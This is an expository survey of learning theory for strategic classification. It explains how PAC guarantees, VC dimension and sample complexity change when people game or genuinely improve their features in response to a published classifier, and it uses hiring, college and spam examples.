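# Learning to classify people who respond to the classifier: gaming, real improvement and the gap to standard learning theory

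## Standard learning guarantees and what changes when people respond

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups by their measured features. A bank, for example, uses one to decide which loan applications to grant. In machine learning, a program chooses the rule using past cases whose correct answers are known. The standard theory of how well this works assumes that cases don't change in response to the rule. This assumption suits hospital scans, but it suits loan applicants less well, because once the bank announces the credit score it wants, everyone just short of that score has a reason to raise their own.

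It matters whether applicants raise their scores by improving or by gaming the rule. An applicant who pays off expensive debt improves, because they become a safer borrower as their score rises. The bank should be glad to lend to them. An applicant who finds a trick that raises the score and changes nothing else is gaming the rule.

Most research on this problem is called strategic classification. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 model by Hardt and colleagues, in which people can change their features at a cost but not their true label. Work on real improvement had mostly focused on how to encourage it until *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) examined how it affects learning. Both lines of work use "agents" to mean the people or other entities being classified, who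 prefer the positive label (the loan, the university place) and can change their features at a cost.

### What the standard theory promises

The theory goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which studies what a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. One of its illustrations is an urn with a very large number of marbles. If no two marbles are alike, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. If there are only S types, a modest sample will, with probability above 99 per cent, include every type except some that together make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Valiant's bound on the number of draws needed is 200(S + ln 100), or about 2,900 for ten types, whatever their proportions. The result is approximate because the sample may miss rare types, and only probable because the sample may occasionally be very unrepresentative. The framework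 is therefore called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

In the modern form of the model, the learner sees m labelled examples drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution D. Each example is a feature vector x with a true label f*(x), which is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). The learner then announces a classifier h, whose standard error is the probability that h(x) differs from f*(x) on a fresh example from D. The learner starts with a class of rules H, such as all cut-offs on a test score, and the problem is realizable if some rule in H is perfectly correct. A learner PAC-learns H if, for any error ε and any confidence 1−δ, some sample size guarantees error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, for every D and every choice of true rule in H. The smallest such sample size is the sample complexity.

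The usual method is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. In a realizable problem, that rule makes no mistakes on the sample. With enough examples, it is also likely to have a low error rate on new cases. A rule whose true error exceeds ε misclassifies each example with probability greater than ε, so it classifies all m examples correctly with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If H contains N rules, the probability that any rule with true error above ε makes no mistakes on the sample is at most N·e^(−εm), which drops to δ once m reaches (1/ε)·ln(N/δ).

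This argument can be extended to cut-offs on a score, even though there are infinitely many of them, because most are indistinguishable on any given sample. Twenty different scores allow 2^20 patterns of acceptance and rejection, a little over a million. Cut-offs can produce only 21 of these, because they accept everyone above the line and reject everyone below it. Rules that accept an interval of scores can produce 211. Learning depends on how fast this number grows with the sample size, which is captured by the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

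Cut-offs have VC dimension 1. A cut-off can accept or reject any single score, but no cut-off accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Intervals have dimension 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. A rule for "medium build" that sets lower and upper limits on both weight and height is a rectangle, and such rectangles have dimension 4. Unions of up to s intervals have dimension 2s, so the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite dimension.

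Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved that, apart from trivial classes and subject to some measure-theoretic conditions, a class is PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Any method that outputs a rule from the class consistent with the sample will then learn the class, given enough data. If the dimension is infinite, no method gives a guarantee that holds for every distribution, however large the sample.

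The theory also gives the number of examples. For a realizable problem with VC dimension d, the best possible sample complexity is, up to a constant factor,

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This bound took decades to establish. Blumer and colleagues had an upper bound with an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term, and Steve Hanneke removed that factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). His learner is not plain empirical risk minimisation. Filmus, Moran and colleagues note in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) that, for some classes, there are empirical risk minimisers that need the extra factor.

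Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is 0.60, and the learner wants error at most 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. Any cut-off that fits the sample meets this target if at least one example falls between 0.58 and 0.60 and at least one between 0.60 and 0.62. With m examples, the chance that either interval is empty is at most 2·0.98^m, so 183 examples suffice. The general bound of Blumer and colleagues gives about 3,700, because it holds for every distribution and every class of VC dimension 1.

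Without the realizable assumption, the ε in the rate becomes ε², as Filmus and colleagues also record, so an error of 0.02 contributes a factor of 2,500 instead of 50. This can happen even without random noise in the labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) considers labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class. It cites an earlier result that the 1/ε² factor remains whenever rules in the class can disagree on arbitrarily many points, as cut-offs on a continuous score can.

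### Why small errors are expensive

No learning method can avoid the 1/ε in the rate, as Blumer and colleagues showed with an argument that needs only two points. Suppose two rules in the class agree on point a and disagree on point b, and that b is drawn with probability ε and a the rest of the time. A sample of m examples misses b with probability (1−ε)^m. The learner then has no evidence about which rule is true, and whatever label it gives b is wrong under one of them, producing an error of ε. To keep the chance of this below δ, the learner needs about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, or roughly 300 for an error of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

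Almost every class contains two such rules. The exceptions are a class with only one rule and a class with two exactly opposite rules, where one example is enough to tell which rule is correct.

Richer classes require more examples. To show this, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, took d points that the class can label in every possible way. They gave one point nearly all the probability and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the others. With fewer than (d−1)/(32ε) examples, the learner will usually have seen at most half of those rare points. Every labelling of the unseen points is still possible, so the learner can do no better than guess, and its error averages at least 2ε. The bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

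In the standard model, therefore, a finite sample cannot guarantee an error of exactly zero, except in trivial classes or for specially favourable distributions. But the two-point proof tacitly assumes that anyone who starts at b is still at b when the classifier labels them, which is why a wrong label at b counts as an error.

### What publication changes

PAC learning requires the training examples and later cases to come from the same distribution. Publishing the rule breaks that requirement. Suppose an employer hires on a test, candidates' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and each candidate can shift their score by up to 0.05. The employer publishes a cut-off of 0.62. In the next round, nobody scores between 0.57 and 0.62, and the 5% of candidates who would have scored there now score 0.62 or slightly higher. A published cut-off of 0.70 would instead have left a gap between 0.65 and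 0.70 and a cluster at or just above 0.70.

Each rule the learner might publish therefore has its own later distribution, so there is no single one to sample from. The learner also chooses its rule only after seeing the data. Shrivastava and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the training and deployment distributions, caused by the classifier itself.

Much of the PAC set-up still applies. The agents' starting positions come from a fixed distribution D, and the learner trains on labelled examples of agents who have not yet moved. But the definition of a mistake has to change, and the new definition requires specifying where an agent ends up.

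Each agent at x has a movement set Δ(x), the feature vectors it can reach for less than the positive label is worth to it. (What determines the costs is a separate matter.) The agent's response to a published classifier h is then simple. If h already accepts x, the agent stays. If h rejects x and also rejects everything in Δ(x), moving would be pointless and the agent stays again. Otherwise it moves to some point in Δ(x) that h accepts. Attias and colleagues collect the possible end points in the reaction set, Δ_h(x):

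- Δ_h(x) = {x} if h(x) = 1, or if h(x′) = 0 for every x′ in Δ(x);
- Δ_h(x) = {x′ in Δ(x) : h(x′) = 1} otherwise.

Agents in this model know h exactly but do not know f*. They aim to be accepted, and whether they also really improve depends on where the accepted points happen to lie. Knowing h exactly is an idealisation. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) starts from people who act on their beliefs about how a system works, and those beliefs can be wrong.

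### Three ways to count a mistake

An agent starts at x and is at x′ after responding to the classifier, with x′ = x if it doesn't move. Each of the three error rates below is a share of agents drawn from D.

| Error | The agent counts as misclassified if | Assumption about moves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | h(x) ≠ f*(x) | Nobody moves |
| Gaming | h(x′) ≠ f*(x) | The features change and the true label does not |
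| Improvement | h(x′) ≠ f*(x′) | The true label is that of the new position |

The gaming and improvement errors differ only in the argument of f*. Both describe the same people making the same moves, but a move can change a person's true label only under the improvement error.

A reaction set may contain many points, and the definition so far doesn't specify which one the agent picks. The choice doesn't affect the gaming error, because h gives every point in the reaction set the same label and f*(x) depends only on the starting point. It can affect the improvement error, because some accepted points may be truly positive and others not. Attias and colleagues assume the worst case, so an agent counts as misclassified if h and f* disagree at any point in its reaction set.

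The argument for this worst-case convention is that a guarantee proved under it holds however agents really choose. Agents who do not know f* can hardly aim for its negative points, but they can still land on them when the points that h wrongly accepts are easier to reach than the ones it rightly accepts. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) shows that one can always construct preferences that would produce the worst-case choice. The convention is less safe for negative results, because a proof that some class is impossible to learn may depend on agents choosing badly. Shrivastava and colleagues instead use a fixed rule, under which an agent raises the single feature that gives the most progress per unit of cost and stops exactly at the boundary.

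Sharma and Sun list the three ways an improvement error can arise. The agent may start at a point that h wrongly accepts. It may be truly positive but rejected, with no accepted point within reach. Or h may reject its starting point and wrongly accept another point within its reach. False acceptances therefore do more damage than in the standard model, because nearby agents move to them, while false rejections do less, because an agent who deserves the positive label can often move to a point that h accepts. Moving can even make an agent worse. Attias and colleagues give the example of an athlete with real endurance who trains for a strength test and loses the endurance that the selectors wanted.

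### One cut-off under three definitions

In the hiring test, scores are again uniform on [0,1], the true cut-off is 0.60 (candidates at or above it can do the job), and everyone can change their score by up to 0.05. The table shows how much the three errors can differ, as the percentage of candidates misclassified at several published cut-offs.

| Published cut-off | Standard error | Gaming error | Improvement error |
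|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the hiring cutoff is 0.58 and nobody moves, the only mistakes are the candidates between 0.58 and 0.60, whom the employer hires and should not. If people respond, those between 0.53 and 0.58 also move up and get hired. Under gaming they are as unqualified as before, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. Under improvement they become better, but the worst-case convention assumes they stop at 0.58, still short of 0.60, and counts all of them as errors. If each of them instead climbed as far as they could, those who started at 0.55 or above would reach 0.60, and the improvement error would be 4 per cent.

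With the threshold at 0.62, the candidates who move are those between 0.57 and 0.62. Under gaming, the ones who started below 0.60 are bad hires, which accounts for the 3 per cent. Under improvement there are no bad hires, because everyone who reaches 0.62 has become qualified by then. The employer also loses no qualified candidates, since those between 0.60 and 0.62 can reach the threshold.

In the gaming column, everyone can raise their score by 0.05 without really improving, so a published cut-off of t admits exactly the people who start at t − 0.05 or above. Its gaming error therefore equals the error that a cut-off 0.05 lower has in the standard setting, and is zero only at t = 0.65. As in the standard setting, a learner with a finite sample will almost surely miss the one right cut-off by a little. The improvement error is zero at every cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65. A learner can land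 inside this band without knowing exactly where its edges are, so a finite number of examples can lead to zero error.

However, the improvement error jumps at the lower edge of the band. A published cut-off of 0.599 has a standard error of 0.1 per cent but an improvement error of 5.1 per cent, because everyone from 0.549 upwards can get in without becoming qualified. Worst-case tie-breaking explains little of this, since candidates who do the least work that gets them hired will stop at 0.599 anyway. Above 0.65, by contrast, the improvement error rises gradually from zero, by one percentage point for each further 0.01.

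Shrivastava and colleagues proved that the best cut-offs fall in the same order as in this example whenever there is a single score and the probability of being qualified rises strictly with it. The cut-off that minimises improvement error is then at least as high as the one that minimises standard error and no higher than the one that minimises gaming error. In the example, an employer who cannot tell whether candidates will game or improve can publish a cut-off of 0.65 and make no mistakes either way, provided the reach is 0.05. If the reach is only 0.03, the same cut-off turns away the 2 per cent of candidates between 0.60 and 0.62, who are qualified but cannot reach 0.65.

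## How an agent decides whether and where to move

In the hiring example, we assumed without explanation that every candidate could shift their score by up to 0.05. Most of the literature derives such limits from a game. The learner publishes a classifier, and each agent weighs the benefit of acceptance against the cost of changing its features. The agent's movement set contains the changes worth making.

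### Publishing first, answering second

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The first player can therefore predict the best response to each possible move and choose the move that gives it the best result. For example, an employer who wants everyone who scores above 0.60 may publish a cutoff of 0.65 because it expects candidates to raise their scores to reach it.

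*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied the idea to spam. An email provider commits to a filter, and senders, who can probe it, rewrite their messages. Brückner and Scheffer thought much earlier work was too pessimistic in assuming that senders want to hurt the filter as much as possible, because a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants. Their earlier model, in which both sides move at once, loses its guarantees if the sender has seen the filter or if the game has several equilibria. The Stackelberg version avoids both problems but still assumes that senders respond rationally.

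They trained filters on 400 messages sampled from the oldest 4,000 in each of four email collections, and tested them on the later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine (a standard method for fitting a linear classifier) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It beat the simultaneous-move model in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, so the order of play made little difference to accuracy. The later emails were real, but their senders had never faced these filters, so the experiment shows that the filters coped better with changes in spam over time but can't show how senders would have responded to them.

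Most later work builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The learner, "Jury", knows what changes cost and sees labelled examples. It publishes a classifier and tries to minimise the gaming error. The agent, "Contestant", receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus the cost of any change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected agent moves only if it can reach an accepted point at a cost below 2. The two players' interests can coincide, as when a good student applies to a good college.

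More generally, let acceptance be worth β and let c(x, x′) be the cost of moving from x to x′. A rejected agent gets 0 by staying and β − c(x, x′) by moving to an accepted point, so it moves if the cheapest accepted point costs less than β. This gives the movement set:

Δ(x) = {x′ : c(x, x′) < β}.

The movement set depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, since doubling both leaves it unchanged. For the gaming error, the learner needs to know only this set, but the improvement error can also depend on the costs within it.

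The model assumes that everyone wants the positive label, which isn't always true. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of early COVID-19 testing, which some low-income workers without paid leave preferred to avoid. In its model, each agent's benefit can take any value, including a negative one.

### What a move costs

Papers differ mainly in how they specify the cost of moving. The table shows the common choices, where g(x) is a cost attached to being at x, α_j is the cost of raising feature j by one unit, and k is a cost per unit of distance.

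| Model | Cost of moving from x to x′ | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | max{0, g(x′) − g(x)} | Every point priced below g(x) + β |
| Per-feature | Sum over features of α_j · max{0, x′_j − x_j} | Any decreases, plus increases costing less than β in total |
| Distance | k times the distance from x to x′ | A ball of radius β/k around x |
| Manipulation graph | None stated | Every point with an edge from x |

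Separable costs suit cases where each state has a price that doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because the number predicts success. Going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost. (Their general definition allows different price functions for the starting point and the destination.)

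The drawback of a separable cost is that moving to a state with the same or a lower price is always free. At least one direction between any two states therefore has zero cost, so a separable cost can't describe a feature that nobody can change, such as place of birth.

Free moves can also have odd effects when there are several features. Suppose a college looks at an applicant's grade and volunteering, and that raising the grade costs 4 per unit and raising volunteering costs 1. Hardt and colleagues' linear cost, a special case of the separable kind, multiplies each feature's change by its unit cost, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. An applicant could then give up one unit of grade and gain four units of volunteering at zero cost. Under the per-feature cost that Shrivastava and colleagues use, lowering the grade doesn't offset the cost of volunteering, so the same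 move costs 4.

When cost depends on distance, every move has a positive cost. In *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), acceptance is worth 1 and moving costs k per unit of distance, so agents can move anywhere within a ball of radius 1/k. The cost is the same in every direction, which suits features that are about as hard to raise as to lower. As Sundaram and colleagues note, such costs are not separable, and the results for separable costs don't carry over to them.

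A manipulation graph describes the moves available to an agent without using a cost function. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, credit the idea to Zhang and Conitzer (2021). They define the graph's nodes as the possible feature vectors, with an edge from x to x′ exactly when an agent at x can change its features to x′. Every node also has an edge to itself, since an agent can always keep its current features. An edge can be one-way, and the set of reachable points can have any shape.

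Any cost function can be turned into such a graph. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) draws an edge from one point to another wherever the cost of moving is no more than the benefit of acceptance. If the original graph has costs on its edges, an agent may be able to follow several edges in a row before the total cost exceeds that benefit. For example, when acceptance is worth 1 and each edge costs 0.4, an agent can take two steps but not three. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) therefore uses an expanded graph that directly joins any two points connected by a path with a total cost of at most 1. The expanded graph records which points each agent can reach, which is enough to compute the gaming error, but it no longer records which accepted neighbour has the lowest cost.

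### An algorithm for separable costs

With separable costs, the learner only has to choose one number. For any classifier, let s be the lowest price of any state it accepts. In Hardt and colleagues' game, moving to that lowest-priced state is worth the cost to an agent if the agent's own price is above s − 2. If that move isn't worth the cost, neither is a move to any other accepted state. Once everyone has moved, the classifier therefore accepts the same agents as a cut-off at price s would, so the learner loses nothing by replacing even a complicated classifier with this cut-off.

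Their algorithm searches for the best cut-off on the price:

1. Compute the price of each agent in the sample.
2. For each candidate cut-off s, predict that agents priced above s − 2 will be accepted.
3. Count how many of these predictions disagree with the true labels.
4. Publish the cut-off with the fewest disagreements.

A sample of m agents needs at most m + 1 candidates, because the count changes only when the cut-off passes an agent.

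Hardt and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the algorithm's accuracy is very likely to be within ε of the best any classifier could achieve against agents who game. This holds for every distribution and every true rule, and the running time and number of examples are polynomial in 1/ε. The result holds even for true rules that are computationally hard to learn in the standard setting, because agents can move freely between states that are equally hard to reach, so the fine distinctions between those states that made the rule hard to learn no longer matter.

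But that lost detail may have been useful. The guarantee compares the algorithm with the best possible result under gaming, which can be poor. If the difficulty of reaching an agent's position is unrelated to the agent's true label, the best classifier does no better than giving everyone the more common label.

Hardt and colleagues extended the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, but the running time grows exponentially in k. Every cost function on a finite set of points has this form, though k may have to be as large as the square of the number of points. They also proved that getting very close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard for general costs. This remains true even if the cost is an ordinary distance and the learner already knows every true label, so more data wouldn't help.

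### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 tips about places, some of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. They used 15 of the 60 available features and set the cost of changing each one to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose. The cost coefficient was 1 for removing a web link or phone number or gaining followers, and 0.1 for adding words or capital letters. They described these values as rather arbitrary.

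The experiment simulated the spammers' responses by computing where each one would move if it followed the model. Hardt and colleagues trained their classifier on a distorted version of the costs so that it wouldn't have perfect knowledge of them. The simulated spammers responded to a different version, which mixed the linear cost with squared distance. The classifier beat a support vector machine even when spammers could move only a little.

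Levanon and Rosenfeld repeated the experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) and reported approximate accuracies. Half of their data was spam, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Classifier | Conditions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nobody moves | 81 |
| Ordinary | Agents move | 54 |
| Hardt and colleagues | Agents move, cost almost purely linear | 69 |
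| Hardt and colleagues | Agents move, larger share of squared distance | Falls to 50 |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld | Agents move, squared-distance share of 0.2 or more | 80 |

The ordinary classifier lost nearly all its value once agents moved. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm recovered about half of the loss when its assumption about costs was nearly right, and none when the assumption was clearly wrong. This seems to conflict with their own finding that the algorithm still beat the support vector machine when the squared-distance share was 0.1 and 0.3.

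Levanon and Rosenfeld's method predicts where each training example would move under the current classifier, measures the error after the move, and adjusts the classifier to reduce it. It replaces the agent's all-or-nothing decision to move with a smooth approximation so that standard optimisation methods can be used. Its 80 per cent result depended on knowing the true cost function, which the simulation supplied but a real email provider would have to estimate.

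### The best response to a linear rule

When each feature has its own cost, a simple formula describes how agents respond to a linear rule. A linear rule multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j, adds the results to get a score, and accepts anyone whose score is at least b. Shrivastava and colleagues assume no weight is negative, so agents never gain by lowering a feature.

Raising feature j by one unit adds w_j to the score and costs α_j, so each unit of cost spent on it buys w_j/α_j of score. An agent who spreads spending over several features gets an average of these rates, which can't exceed the best single rate. It therefore does best to put everything into the feature with the highest w_j/α_j. Since acceptance is worth β, the most it can profitably add to its score is

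S = β · max_j (w_j/α_j).

Agents who score between b − S and b move, and they stop as soon as they reach b. Everyone else stays put.

Suppose the college gives the grade a weight of 2 and volunteering a weight of 1, and accepts scores of 5 or more. The costs are still 4 for the grade and 1 for volunteering, and acceptance is worth 1. One unit of cost raises the score by half a point through the grade or one point through volunteering, so S = 1 and applicants scoring between 4 and 5 move. An applicant with a grade of 1 and volunteering of 2.2 scores 4.2. They can reach 5 by adding 0.8 of volunteering at a cost of 0.8. Raising their grade by 0.4 would also get them there, but it would cost 1.6, which is more than acceptance is worth.

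Every applicant who moves therefore volunteers more, although the grade has twice the weight. To make them work on their grades instead, the college would have to give the grade more than four times the weight of volunteering. The switch is abrupt, since everyone who moves still volunteers more at a ratio of 3.9 but raises their grades at 4.1. This matters little to a college concerned only with gaming, but it matters a lot if better grades make better students and volunteering doesn't.

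If the cost depends on the distance moved, applicants instead take the shortest route to the cut-off, which changes every feature in proportion to its weight. They would therefore raise their grades twice as much as their volunteering. Brückner and Scheffer's senders also move in the direction of the filter's weights, because their cost is based on squared distance.

Under Hardt and colleagues' linear cost, an applicant with a grade of 1 and volunteering of 1 could raise their score under the college's rule from 3 to 5 at no cost, by swapping the grade for four more units of volunteering. To prevent this, the college would have to replace its weights of 2 and 1 with weights proportional to the costs, 4 and 1.

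### Raising the cut-off

With per-feature costs, the college can undo gaming as the employer did in the hiring test, by keeping its weights and raising the cut-off by S, from 5 to 6. Only applicants who start at 5 or above will find the new cut-off worth reaching.

Shrivastava and colleagues proved that this correction works for every linear rule with non-negative weights, even if the original rule makes mistakes. So the best such rule against gaming is the best ordinary rule with its cut-off raised by S. A similar correction works for distance costs. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) raises the cut-off by 1/k, the furthest an agent will move when acceptance is worth 1.

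The correction is exact only under several conditions:

- **The learner knows the costs.** If volunteering really costs 2 per unit, S is only 0.5, and a cut-off of 6 shuts out applicants who start between 5 and 5.5. If it costs 0.5, S is 2, and everyone from 4 upwards gets in.
- **Everyone has the same reach.** If some applicants can add 0.5 to their score and others 1.5, no single cut-off is right for both groups. *The Strategic Perceptron* allows for slightly unequal reach, provided the learner knows the range.
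- **Agents have room to move.** If volunteering is capped at 3, an applicant with a grade of 1 and volunteering of 3 starts at 5 but can't add the extra point that way. Raising their grade enough would cost 2, so the college loses someone it meant to accept.
- **Agents can see the rule.** Applicants who start between 5 and 6 have to know that they need 6 and that volunteering is the cheapest way to get there. Keeping the rule secret can also backfire, as Shao and colleagues found for agents who rely on past rules.

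Learners can prepare for some uncertainty about the cost of moving. In a simulation by Levanon and Rosenfeld, a learner that overestimated this cost was 74 per cent accurate, while one that knew the true cost was nearly 100 per cent accurate. Training for the worst case over a range of plausible costs raised accuracy to 91 per cent. Costs may also change in response to the classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that uses two classifiers in turn, where the first affects how much it costs later agents to respond to the second.

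The raised cut-off also works only if all applicants game when the benefit is worth the effort. An applicant who starts at 5.5 and refuses to pad their volunteering is rejected, although the college wanted to accept them.

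## How many examples are needed when moves are only gaming

When it is already clear which agents should be accepted, raising the cut-off can often undo gaming. Usually, though, the learner has to work out whom to accept from labelled examples, and gaming can change how many it needs. Gaming leaves this number unchanged for some classes of rules, but for others no number of examples is enough.

### The induced class

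Under gaming, all that matters about a published classifier h is whom it ends up accepting. An agent gets in if h accepts any point it can reach, including its starting point, since staying is free. This defines a second classifier, h^Δ, which acts on starting positions:

h^Δ(x) = 1 if h(x′) = 1 for some x′ in Δ(x), and 0 otherwise.

The gaming error of h is the standard error of h^Δ. In the hiring test, if h is a cut-off of 0.65, h^Δ is a cut-off of 0.60. The rules h^Δ for all h in H make up the induced class, H^Δ. Learning H when agents game is therefore the same problem as learning H^Δ when they don't move. The standard theory applies, with the VC dimension of H^Δ in place of that of H.

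A cut-off on a score induces another cut-off, so the dimension of cut-offs stays at 1. A rule that accepts scores from a to b induces one that accepts scores from a − 0.05 to b + 0.05, so the dimension of intervals stays at 2. Gaming does not increase the number of examples needed in either case.

The dimension can also fall, because different rules may classify people identically once they have moved. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that it can drop from infinity to 0. For example, suppose everyone can reach every point and H contains every rule that accepts at least one point. Every rule then ends up accepting everyone, so there is nothing left to learn, but the learner misclassifies anyone who deserves the negative label.

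### Why fitting the sample fails

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, studied a learner that has labelled examples of agents before they move and knows which moves are possible. The goal is a low gaming error. They used a three-point example to show that ordinary empirical risk minimisation can fail completely. Half the agents start at A and are truly negative, half start at B and are truly positive, and none start at C. Agents who start at A can move only to B, and agents who start at B can move only to C.

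A rule that fits the sample must reject A and accept B. Once the learner publishes it, the agents at A move to B, and the rule is wrong about half of all agents. More data doesn't help, because the rule already fits the data perfectly. Accepting only C would give no errors, since agents at B can move there and agents at A can't. But ordinary empirical risk minimisation never chooses that rule, because it misclassifies every example at B in the sample, where agents haven't moved yet.

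Zhang and Conitzer's remedy is to work out, for each example and each candidate rule, whether the agent could reach an accepted point, and to compare that outcome with the true label. This is empirical risk minimisation on the induced class. If the induced class has VC dimension d′, the method gets within ε of the best rule in H using on the order of

(d′ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, and no method can manage with fewer, up to a constant factor. The ε is squared because the problem need not be realizable.

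They also showed that d′ can be far smaller or far larger than the VC dimension of H. In their example of a small d′, a financial institution selects customers by their savings, and customers can present any balance up to their true one. Every rule then in effect accepts everyone above some cut-off, so the class of all possible rules has infinite VC dimension but its induced class has dimension 1. An institution that wants customers with low savings can't select them without also accepting everyone with more.

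d′ can be large even when the rules each accept a single point, a class of dimension 1. Suppose there are three agents and eight destinations, one for each subset of the agents, and only the agents in a subset can reach its destination. A rule that accepts one destination then admits exactly the agents in the matching subset, so the rules can split the three agents into accepted and rejected in all eight ways. The same construction works for any number of agents.

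One way to prevent this growth is to publish only incentive-compatible rules, under which nobody gains by moving. If an agent at x can move to an accepted point, such a rule must accept x as well. For these rules, Zhang and Conitzer proved a bound on the number of examples needed that doesn't depend on H. The bound replaces the VC dimension with the size of the largest set of points in which no point can reach another, even through a chain of moves. In the savings example this size is 1, because the richer of any two customers can present the poorer one's balance.

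If agents can always make a two-step move in a single step, this restriction does not reduce accuracy, because every induced rule is incentive-compatible. Otherwise, it can reduce accuracy severely. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner give the example of whole-number scores that everyone can raise or lower by 1, where the only incentive-compatible rules accept everyone or reject everyone. The hiring test has the same problem, because steps of 0.05 link every score to every other.

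### Counting forced moves as mistakes

Lechner and Urner proposed minimising a different loss, which balances accuracy with discouraging moves. Their learner also knows the manipulation graph and sees agents who haven't moved. A rule incurs this loss on an agent if it gives the agent's starting point the wrong label, or if it rejects that point but accepts another that the agent can reach. The second condition covers qualified agents too, since they shouldn't have to change their features to get what they deserve.

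In the hiring test, every cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65 has a loss of 5 per cent under this definition, because the 5 per cent of candidates just below the cut-off all have a reason to move. At 0.60 these candidates are unqualified and get in, while at 0.65 they are qualified but have to make an effort. If scores weren't uniform, the better cut-off would depend on which of these two groups was smaller. The gaming error, by contrast, is always lowest at 0.65, where it is zero.

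Lechner and Urner showed that no proper learner can learn a certain class of VC dimension 1 under this loss, even if some rule in the class has zero loss. An improper learner, which may publish a rule from outside the class, can learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the graph. They adapted both proofs from work by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) on adversarial inputs, where an adversary moves each input to whatever point will make the classifier wrong.

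Under the gaming error, even an improper learner can fail. The case where H contains a perfect rule shows why most clearly. A rule with zero loss under Lechner and Urner's definition labels every starting point correctly before any move, so the true labels follow a rule in H, which has finite dimension. A rule with zero gaming error only has to be right after agents move, so the true labels follow a rule in the induced class. If that class has infinite dimension, any finite sample leaves too many possible labelings open, and letting the learner publish rules outside H doesn't eliminate them.

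A proper learner can still succeed under Lechner and Urner's loss if a second class also has finite VC dimension. For each rule, this class contains the set of agents whom the rule rejects but who can get accepted by moving.

They also examine what happens if the learner has the wrong graph. Under a given rule, two graphs may disagree about whether a rejected agent can reach acceptance. The distance between the graphs is the largest share of agents, over all rules in H, for whom they disagree. The true loss of a rule is at most its standard error, plus the share of rejected agents who could reach acceptance under the assumed graph, plus this distance. Estimating the distance requires no true labels. If another dimension is finite, a learner can also learn a suitable graph from examples, but each example must list every move available to that agent.

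### Linear rules and unequal agents

In Sundaram and colleagues' model, the benefit of acceptance differs between agents and can be negative. Each training example records an agent's original features, true label and strength of preference, and the loss is again the gaming error. Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension as the largest number of agents, each with a position and a preference, that the class can classify in every possible way after they respond. If this dimension is d, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough. When agents really improve, a finite strategic VC dimension doesn't ensure learnability.

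With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any class of rules, provided nobody is indifferent to the outcome. It is at most 1 if everyone wants the positive label equally. This is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which chooses only one number.

Linear rules on l features have an ordinary VC dimension of l + 1. Sundaram and colleagues proved that the strategic VC dimension of these rules is also l + 1 if the cost of a move is a norm (a measure of distance such as ordinary length) that is the same for everyone. When agents also have equal preferences, the dimension is unchanged because gaming only shifts a linear rule's cut-off, so the induced rules are linear too. The result still holds when preferences differ. If agents can move freely in some directions, the dimension falls by one for each independent direction, because features that agents can change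 freely can't help tell them apart.

Other classes are less robust. For rules that each accept a single point, differences in preference alone can raise the dimension from 1 to any chosen number.

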